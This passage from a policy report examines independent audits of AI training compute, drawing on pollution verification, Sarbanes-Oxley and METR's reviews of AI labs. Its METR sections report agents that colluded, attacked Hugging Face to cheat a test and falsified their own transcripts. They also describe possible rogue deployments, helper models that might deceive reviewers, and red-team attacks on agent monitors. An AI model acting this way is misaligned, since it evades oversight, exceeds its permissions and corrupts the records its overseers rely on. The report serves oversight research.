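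A compute regulator could make the same mistake by assuming that any developer without utilisation records had run its chips at 60% of their peak speed, the high end of the usual range. This would encourage developers to keep records, but it would also give those that had not kept any a reason to fabricate them.

Some of these verifiers were not chosen by the plants they checked. An enforcement case in Xuchang Ecology and Environment Bureau's *许昌市生态环境局典型案例* shows that the province had arranged for SinoCarbon to verify a local power plant's reports for 2019 and 2020. The case concerned the plant's missing allowances, not false data, and one province's practice may not be typical. A government-appointed verifier can still save money by skipping the work if it expects nobody to repeat it. The Gujarat trial combined random assignment with back-checks, while China's equivalent of those checks,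 the 31 teams, arrived after verifiers had signed the reports.

The ministry changed the reporting rules in the same month. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022), an explanation of the new rules, says that from April 2022 power companies had to follow a revised guideline and to update and carry out data-quality control plans through an official online platform. SinoCarbon, one of the accused firms, told S&P Global that the government's measures would lighten the burden on power companies, weaken the incentive for fraud and bring stricter penalties, but nobody had yet measured their effect. The list of four firms doesn't give a misreporting rate, because it doesn't show how many of the reports they handled were false or how many other firms did the same.

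### Audits of internal control

The United States tightened its rules for auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and detect errors in its accounts. Part (a) requires managers to assess these controls every year. Part (b) requires the company's outside auditor to test them and publish an opinion, called an attestation. A similar audit of compute would check how a developer logs its GPU-hours and who can alter the logs, as well as recalculating the total.

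Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares are exempt from attestation, as are many larger companies with little revenue and "emerging growth companies" in their first few years on the market. Researchers can therefore compare companies with and without it. The latest official review, GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), examined a random sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change, after a rise of $80,000 the year before, when some companies were already preparing. In a separate calculation for 96 companies, adjusted for revenue, fees were 19% higher for those that needed attestation. GAO warns that neither result applies to all listed companies.

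Smaller companies pay more relative to their size. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces figures from the act's early years showing audit fees of 1.14% of revenue for the smallest listed companies and 0.13% for those worth over $1 billion. More recently, an exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Some companies said they would spend such money on research instead. But when Congress considered exempting companies with up to $250 million of publicly held shares, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal's *Mid-size Companies Should Comply with Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011).

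The benefits are harder to find in the data. Companies must restate their published accounts when they discover a serious error, and GAO reports how often each group did so between 2014 and 2016. Emerging growth companies, which are exempt from attestation, restated at 4.0% a year, compared with 2.7% for mid-sized companies with attestation. If attestation explained the whole difference, each restatement it prevented would cost about $17 million in extra audit fees, using GAO's median. But emerging growth companies are also younger, which could explain the difference too. The other exempt companies restated at only 2.5%, so comparing them with the mid-sized companies shows no benefit from attestation.

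Restatements reflect only the errors that are discovered. An auditor who tests a company's controls may prevent some errors and uncover others, and uncovering errors raises the restatement rate even though the accounts have become more reliable. Similarly, if developers corrected their reported FLOP totals more often after compute audits began, the increase could mean that developers had become less honest or that auditors were finding errors that had previously been missed.

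GAO also cites a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had warned of weak controls at 34% of them before the problem became public, and had given the other 66% a favourable opinion. The 34% is not a detection rate in the same sense as the 35% of violations that auditors reported in Gujarat when plants hired them, because the study covers only errors that were published and later discovered. Leaving out errors that nobody found makes auditors look better than they are, while leaving out errors they caught before publication makes them look worse.

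Investors can take a warning about lighter disclosure into account when they price a company's shares. Several studies in GAO's review found that emerging growth companies, which disclose less, had to sell their first shares at lower prices or faced larger gaps between buying and selling prices. These companies paid lower fees but more for capital, which gives some companies a private reason to pay for attestation even when the law does not require it. The market would not reward a developer for auditing a compute total that it files confidentially, so a voluntary audit of that figure would need some other benefit to justify its cost.

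### Inspecting the audit firms

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work, sets their standards and can discipline them. The SEC oversees the board.

Auditors and their clients told GAO that these inspections had made audits more expensive, because inspectors raised more minor issues and wanted more documentation. One audit committee member said that between 2012 and 2024, the hours auditors spent testing the company's controls grew from 3,000 to 8,000, and its audit fees grew from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspections had been consistent. Another survey found that companies' internal compliance costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, so the committee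 member's company may be unusual.

The complaint is still plausible. Inspectors criticise audit firms for missing documents but not for unnecessary ones, which clients also pay for. Auditors can end up putting their effort into whatever inspectors are likely to count, as with the long checklist for auctions in Chile. Inspectors of compute auditors could avoid some of this by repeating a few of the calculations themselves instead of reviewing the auditor's paperwork.

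GAO's review did not measure whether inspection makes audits more accurate. Comparing audits from before and after 2002 wouldn't isolate the effect of inspection either, because the same law introduced both the inspectors and the attestation requirement. The best evidence for checking the auditors therefore comes from pollution regulation. Back-checks were part of the package that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, and only the ministry's own coal samples and visits exposed the failures in China.

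### When the client pays

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. According to Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the safety of bundled loans, and if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* recounts this episode as an argument against AI auditors. An agency that refused to give the top rating would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten its survival.

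Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that an auditor needs a good reputation to keep its clients, and Andersen's other clients did abandon the firm. Suppose an auditor has n clients that pay equal fees, loses one of them if it reports honestly, and loses all of them if someone exposes a false report. The risk of losing every client should then outweigh the loss of one if the probability of exposure is above 1/n. With 300 clients, that threshold is about 0.33%. If three firms shared the audits of a dozen AI developers equally, each would have four clients and the threshold would be 25%.

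Consulting increases the temptation. If one of the 300 clients also buys advice worth three times its audit fee, the auditor risks losing four fees instead of one, and the required probability rises to 1.3%. Andersen was not deterred, even though it had plenty of clients to lose and 1.3% still looks low enough to keep a big firm honest. One explanation is that the partners in charge of a large account may depend on that client much more than the firm does.

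Legal liability can add to the threat if the penalties are high enough. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If an AI auditor would lose a €2 million fee by being honest, and expects a 10% chance of exposure if it isn't, the penalty would have to exceed €20 million to deter it. A small specialist firm couldn't pay that. A ban on future audits would hurt the firm more, but a government would hesitate to impose one if only three firms were qualified to do the work.

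It therefore seems safer to remove the client's choice than to rely on penalties. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors of AI models, with each large developer contributing perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million. They would also rotate assessors after a set period. Such a scheme would have prevented banks from shopping for a rating, but SinoCarbon's staff could still have signed reports on work they had not done, so the fund would also need to pay for back-checks.

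Compute audits could be checked sooner than credit ratings, which are forecasts. A bad rating may look reasonable until the loans fail, but a compute total describes work that has already happened, so a second auditor can test it within weeks if the records are intact.

### Costs before the rules have settled

The second auditor, however, needs a way to determine the correct figure. Emissions verifiers work from a plan that the authority has approved, and American financial auditors from a standard that has been in place since 2007. Compute auditors have no agreed standard for counting discarded versions of a model or for recognising capabilities research, so a dishonest auditor could defend almost any figure by choosing a convention that produces it.

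The €7,700 for a Dutch plant also reflects an established routine. A verifier can use nearly the same procedure for each gas boiler, while every large AI developer has its own software and way of recording jobs. The early years of Sarbanes-Oxley are probably a better guide to what a new kind of audit costs. One study in GAO's review found that fees rose by more than 50% for companies in the year they became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007, compared with around 8% for companies already subject to it. By 2019 to 2023, the median increase in GAO's sample was 13%. The samples differ, and the 2007 standard had removed some procedures, but auditors and companies had also had thousands of audits to learn from. If a dozen developers were audited once a year, compute auditors would need decades to gain as much experience.

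## Independent review at AI companies so far

Since 2025, outside reviewers have examined non-public records at several large AI developers, but none is known to have checked how much compute a model took to train. Most of the reviewers came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. All the developers took part voluntarily.

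### What METR has seen

An early example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. When Anthropic wrote a similar report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. A compute auditor could do the same when a developer refuses to publish its total compute, so readers would at least know whether the omission misleads them.

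METR then reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of models automating AI research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had access to five passages omitted from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the updated review, which suggests that an outside review can change what a company discloses.

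METR (2026) also lists two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own. Both attempts found new vulnerabilities.

METR's broadest exercise, which began in February 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI internally. The *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. Such a deployment could make a company's honest disclosure of its chip use inaccurate.

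In its summaries of these reviews, METR doesn't mention checking against logs any compute total, list of training runs or allocation of chips. The closest item is the information the four companies supplied on "trends in the pace of progress", which may have included compute. METR may also have asked about compute privately, but the public can't rely on an unreported check.

### Six days at OpenAI

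The most detailed public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking for information on how the test was scored so they could cheat.

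Goyal and colleagues note that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly. An outside review therefore depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They had agreed on seven questions with the company:

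1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or never intend to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

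OpenAI had asked for the last question. None of the seven questions concerns training compute. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's own investigation. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out similar behaviour during training since May and agents later breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the review, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in its report. The redacted information included how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved, and some numbers about the scale of the experiments. A compute auditor would handle similar information. OpenAI treated such details as trade secrets even though it was unusually open about the agents'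 reasoning, so an auditor would need an agreed way to confirm that a total is correct, or to say which side of a threshold it falls on, without publishing it.

### Testing whether the records were complete

The reviewers first worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To see how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

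OpenAI then provided a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a particular agent. They also discovered, after writing their earlier drafts, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

A compute auditor could use the same test on a developer's list of training runs. The auditor would draw GPU-hours at random from a cloud company's bills and trace each one to a job the developer had declared. If the auditor traced 99 out of 100, up to about 4.7% of the hours could still be missing from the list, at 95% confidence. For a company with 350,000 H100 chips, 4.7% of a year's hours is enough for about twenty training runs at the EU threshold. To rule out even one such run, the auditor would have to draw about 1,300 hours and trace them all. A computer could do much of this work if the bills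 and the job records used the same labels.

OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the reviewers had no direct access to the systems that stored them. They relied on the company's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. They found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of which appeared to be small tests by the agents. A compute auditor should therefore ask whether AI agents, as well as employees, can alter the logs.

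The reviewers also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read themselves. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR reports that the copies helping the reviewers made errors and that it could not rule out deliberate deception by them. A compute audit would mostly involve adding up numbers, so the auditor could use ordinary software that a second team could rerun.

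A reviewer can depend on a company's goodwill without being paid by it. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and says this affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

A fuller investigation would come closer to a compute audit. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour. They would need training records to answer that, and METR acknowledges that the work could take weeks or months.

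### What four willing companies can show

These reviews show that developers will let outsiders see sensitive material, and that reviewers can get better records by pressing for them. They do not measure how often compute audits detect false declarations. Measuring that would require auditing a set of declarations, some known to be false, and counting how many of the false ones the auditor found.

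The number of companies is also too small to estimate how often developers misreport. If METR had perfectly checked one compute figure at each of the four companies in its pilot and found all four correct, the misreporting rate could still be as high as 53% at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the four were typical. They probably aren't, because a developer with something to hide can refuse to take part, or agree to a review of its models but leave its compute out of scope.

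There is a little evidence on leaks. METR lists two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The logs of a large training run might attract more determined attackers.

### The employees who spoke to evaluators

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He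 believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

OpenAI also denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their open letter describes. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

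Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The relationship had not visibly ended by 22 October, when METR published the results of its three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, but most of that work may predate the dismissals.

The dispute could still make audits less effective. An auditor needs employees to explain which records exist and what the labels in them mean, and METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. If employees think a careless answer could get them fired, they will say less, even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss these three. A compute audit contract could reduce the problem by listing the records employees may discuss and protecting those who answer the auditor's questions about them.

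### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow their progress and let outside evaluators work inside them to confirm the slowdown. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes the terms for Anthropic. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

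Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators monitor its measure of how it allocates compute is the closest arrangement so far to an audit of compute disclosures. No results of such a check are publicly known. The right to redact proprietary material could keep the figures out of a published report, even if the evaluators had confirmed them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the same day that his company would also expand access for outside evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with them and would announce the details within weeks, but it did not say whether the evaluators would see compute records.

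Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and social life with employees will find it hard to criticise them. He also argued that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is a reason to put them in the office. Rotating the evaluators and having a second team recheck a sample of their work would keep some of that access while limiting the effect of friendships. The second team could check a compute total from saved records without working at the company.

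### Commitments and laws on auditing

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review, the accord calls for each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or require anyone to publish the reports.

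Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. That gave any company without an auditor four weeks to choose one, with no official standard to judge it by. The companies also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to have met by then.

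The accord concerns how models behave, particularly whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or gain access to systems in unintended ways. It doesn't require an auditor to check compute. An auditor would need a list of all large training runs to check whether the monitoring covered them, but the company could decline to provide one.

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced developers and whether to define an adequate audit.

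The FRONTIER Act, sponsored in Congress by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits of the largest AI companies. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. In September, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu called for a committee vote. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

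| Measure | Status | What it covers | Does it reach compute disclosures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Controls on model behaviour | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Standards for verification organisations | No such duty reported |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Registry of evaluators | No such duty reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Adequacy of safety protocols | No such duty reported |

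The California laws could still help a future compute audit by providing auditing standards and a list of auditors. For now, though, these auditors would have no declared compute total to check.

### The case for private auditors, and the case against

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information can't solve the problem of trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and need experts to interpret them. An independent auditor could see the details and publish only a conclusion. This approach suits compute disclosures well, since a regulator may need to know only whether a total exceeds a threshold. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have a stake in the market they recommend.

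The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company, instead of mainly judging a particular system. At level 4, they can rule out deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

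On this scale, a compute audit at level 1 or 2 could find honest mistakes and lenient counting, but might miss a developer that had falsified its records consistently. But proving one number may be easier than ruling out deception across a whole company. If a developer rents all its chips, for example, its cloud bills would give an upper limit on its compute, even if the auditor couldn't verify any of the company's safety claims.

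Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, wants the government to license private verifiers. As Scholl describes the proposal, the government would set standards for the outcomes developers must achieve. Developers could choose to join, and those certified by a licensed verifier would gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

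The approach is attractive because elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would check whether a company meets the standard. For compute, legislators would choose the threshold and the verifiers would count the operations. Protection from lawsuits would also give developers a reason to pay for an audit that customers and investors would not reward. Competition could lead verifiers to develop better measurements.

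Scholl replies that competition would reward speed and leniency instead. A developer wants its certificate quickly, and some of its customers may see light oversight as an advantage, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. A verifier that did more than the minimum would lose business, as a strict credit rating agency once did.

Based on the earlier figures, speed would probably matter most. For the example company with €40 billion in turnover, each day's delay to a new model could postpone about €5.5 million in revenue. That revenue wouldn't necessarily be lost, but the company could still sensibly pay twice the €2 million fee for an auditor that finishes a day sooner.

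Random assignment would prevent such choices, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve methods for measuring safety. The objection is serious for audits of dangerous capabilities, where nobody yet knows the best test. It is weaker for a compute total, because competent auditors using the same counting rules should get roughly the same answer. A public fund could pay separately for research into better methods.

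Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but limit their dependence on clients through standard contracts and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a shared pool of money, an idea Anthropic also supports.

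Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in the same report that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. That could ruin an audit meant to improve a company's safety culture, but it would do less damage to a compute audit, where the minimum is an accurate number. If certification is voluntary, as in Freedman's scheme, a developer with an undeclared training run could stay out and give up only the protection from lawsuits.

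## What a verified compute figure is worth

Economists value a piece of information by how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker has it in advance. By this measure, a verified compute figure is worth nothing if the decision would be the same whatever the figure turned out to be.

### Applying safety duties

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that the true total is above it. Assume the safety duties would cost €30 million and would prevent €120 million of expected harm if the model is above the threshold, but only €5 million if it is below. Imposing them would then produce a net gain of €90 million in the first case and a net loss of €25 million in the second.

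Without an audit, the regulator should accept the declaration, because imposing the duties regardless would lose €13.5 million on average. An auditor who made no mistakes would let the regulator impose the duties only when they are worthwhile, for an average gain of €9 million. An auditor who catches 60% of false figures would be worth €5.4 million, which is more than the €2 million fee assumed earlier. At that fee, this audit pays for itself if the regulator thinks at least 3.7% of such declarations are false.

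More suspicion does not always make an audit more valuable. If the regulator thinks more than about 22% of declarations are false, then without an audit it does better to impose the duties on everyone, so an audit helps only by sparing honest developers. At 60%, an infallible audit is worth €10 million, but one that catches only 60% of false figures is worth nothing. After a clean report from that audit, the chance that the figure is false is still 37.5%, which is above the 22% threshold, so the regulator would impose the duties anyway.

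This example counts only the lies an auditor catches, not those that the prospect of an audit deters.

A declared total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly worth checking for this purpose, because the duties apply whether or not it is accurate. A verified figure is most useful before release, when the European Commission can't yet test the model but can still insist on safety work. Once the model is on the market, the Commission can test it and designate it based on its capabilities, so the compute figure adds little.

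### Holding a company to a slowdown

A verified compute figure is worth more when a developer has promised to slow down, because other companies may base their own plans on that promise. Suppose a developer gains €1 billion from slowing down if its rival does the same, perhaps by avoiding a costly accident, but loses €3 billion in sales if the rival doesn't slow down. If it believes there is a 60% chance that the rival is keeping its promise, slowing down would lose €600 million on average, so it won't. A reliable check would let it slow down only when the rival has, which is worth €600 million on average, or 300 times the assumed audit fee. The check would also give the rival a reason to keep its promise.

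Lifland argued in November 2026 that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs verified disclosure of how companies divide their compute. Some proposals limit an input directly, for example by capping AI research at 10% of a company's compute. Others require only safeguards, such as better monitoring, but a regulator would still have to restrict companies that lack them, perhaps by stopping all their training runs above a certain size. A company could evade any such restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips hidden from auditors. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that it isn't using any others.

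Lifland applies this to a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model internally. An auditor would have to show that none of the company's internal jobs runs the model. The company might also let outside customers use the model for AI research and bring the results back in, or do its research with a competitor's model. Anthropic has adopted such a rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable.

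Lifland also argues that delaying training runs is not enough. While a company waits, its researchers can keep finding better methods, and when it trains the next model, it can use them all at once. He calls this stock of unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, or that China could steal it. To prevent the build-up, a rule would have to limit the compute that goes into research, and an auditor could enforce that only by checking how the company divides its chips.

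Lifland rates his confidence as medium. He is persuasive about hidden chips, but not every promise needs a full account of what each chip did. At the rates used earlier, a company with 350,000 H100s that leaves 1% of a year's chip-hours unexplained could hide about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company has promised not to start a run of 10^27 FLOP, that is less than a twentieth of the compute it would need to break the promise. A rough count of chips and large jobs would be enough to verify this promise. A cap on research is harder to verify because the auditor has to trust or test the labels on many small jobs.

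Agreements between countries would need more than an auditor with access to logs, since neither side would trust records that the other controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One scheme requires verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, which can run checks without revealing secrets.

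### A delay that outsiders cannot check

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. The best-known step is Anthropic's decision to delay the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

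TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, is some indirect evidence of the delay. In it, the company told investors that it had recently put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, TechTrenches believes Anthropic did move something. But the statement does not show how long the delay is or what the chips are doing in the meantime.

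An auditor could test the claim in three steps. Planning documents and chip reservations from before the announcement would show whether Anthropic had intended to start in November. Job records from the largest clusters would show whether a big run started early. The division of chips would show how the company used the computing power it had set aside, which matters most for judging whether the delay slowed anything. If a company reserves 20% of its chips for the postponed run and normally uses 30% for experiments, giving the idle chips to its researchers would raise their computing power by two-thirds for six weeks. The company would have kept its promise, but it might have added to the overhang that worries Lifland.

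There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller research runs continue and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. He also says that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm all this, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given such evaluators employees' full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

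Amodei would rather have the law block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures than cap the compute used to make AI more capable. His approach relies mostly on capability tests, but a compute check would still be useful, because a company could train a forbidden model on hidden chips and never submit it for testing.

### Insurers, investors and forecasters

An insurer that covers harm caused by AI models would like to charge more for riskier models. Suppose it expects to pay out €2 million on a model below a compute threshold and €10 million on one above it, and that 10% of the developers who declare a total below the threshold are lying. False declarations then cost the insurer an average of €800,000 per policy declared below the threshold, so it would not pay €2 million to audit each one. It could instead audit only after a claim, and refuse to pay if the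 declaration was false. If one policy in fifty leads to a claim, this costs about €40,000 per policy. Townsend's investor likewise inspects only the firms that say they can't pay. Pricing by compute also assumes that compute predicts claims, and insurers probably have too few AI claims so far to know whether it does.

Investors care about compute because it is expensive and limits how many customers a company can serve. A listed company's audited accounts already show what it spends on chips and cloud services, so a verified FLOP count for one model would add little. It is also hard to tell how investors react to news about compute. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement. TechTrenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced funds to buy it, so the announcement may explain little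 of the rise. An investor who learned the truth about the delay before others could make a lot of money, but mostly at the expense of whoever took the other side of the trade.

Forecasters can use rough compute figures. If the compute behind leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, overestimating today's compute by a factor of two shifts the forecast date for reaching a given level of compute by about five and a half months. A 30% overestimate shifts it by about two months. These shifts are small compared with the disagreement over when AI will reach a given level of ability, and errors for different companies partly cancel out.

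The division of chips would be more useful to forecasters, because verified shares from a few large companies could replace the ones Kumar and Manning had to assume in their projections. But evidence from inside a company can help forecasters even if it doesn't include compute. According to WPXI, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

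### Is compute the right thing to check?

The case for auditing compute totals depends on a link between compute and what a model can do. In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for compute thresholds to work well. Later developments have strengthened her argument.

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, and using more compute for it reliably produced better models. Reinforcement learning has weakened that relationship. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after it, although this stage used only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A regulator who adds the two amounts together wrongly treats each operation as equally important. Epoch also estimates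 that compute for such reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total.

The link between training compute and capability weakens further when a model learns from another model. Epoch's early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Some improvements don't change the training compute figure at all. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes an existing model much better at programming by giving it access to files and software tools.

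A more accurate audit can't fix this. Suppose two models with the same training compute can differ in ability as much as if one had used ten times more, roughly the saving that Pistillo and Villalobos attribute to reusing an existing model. If the auditor's measurement is also uncertain by a factor of two, and the two errors are independent, the overall uncertainty about a model's ability is equivalent to a factor of about 11 in compute. Reducing the measurement error to 10% only lowers that to just over 10.

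A weaker link between compute and risk also lowers the value of the check in the first example. Suppose models on either side of the threshold now pose more similar risks, so the duties prevent €45 million of harm for a model above it and €25 million for one below it. If a declaration has a 10% chance of being false, an infallible check is worth only €1.5 million, which is less than its fee.

Erben and colleagues accept that pre-training compute has become a poorer guide to capabilities. They still defend compute thresholds because every alternative is harder to estimate early and harder for outsiders to check. They recommend using a threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for a closer look. Epoch similarly expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute, even though compute totals are a poor way to rank those models.

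If compute is only a first filter, auditors need to check just the few models near the cut-off. Whoever sets the filter should also ask about teacher models and later training, since an accurate total that leaves out those stages could let a very capable model through.

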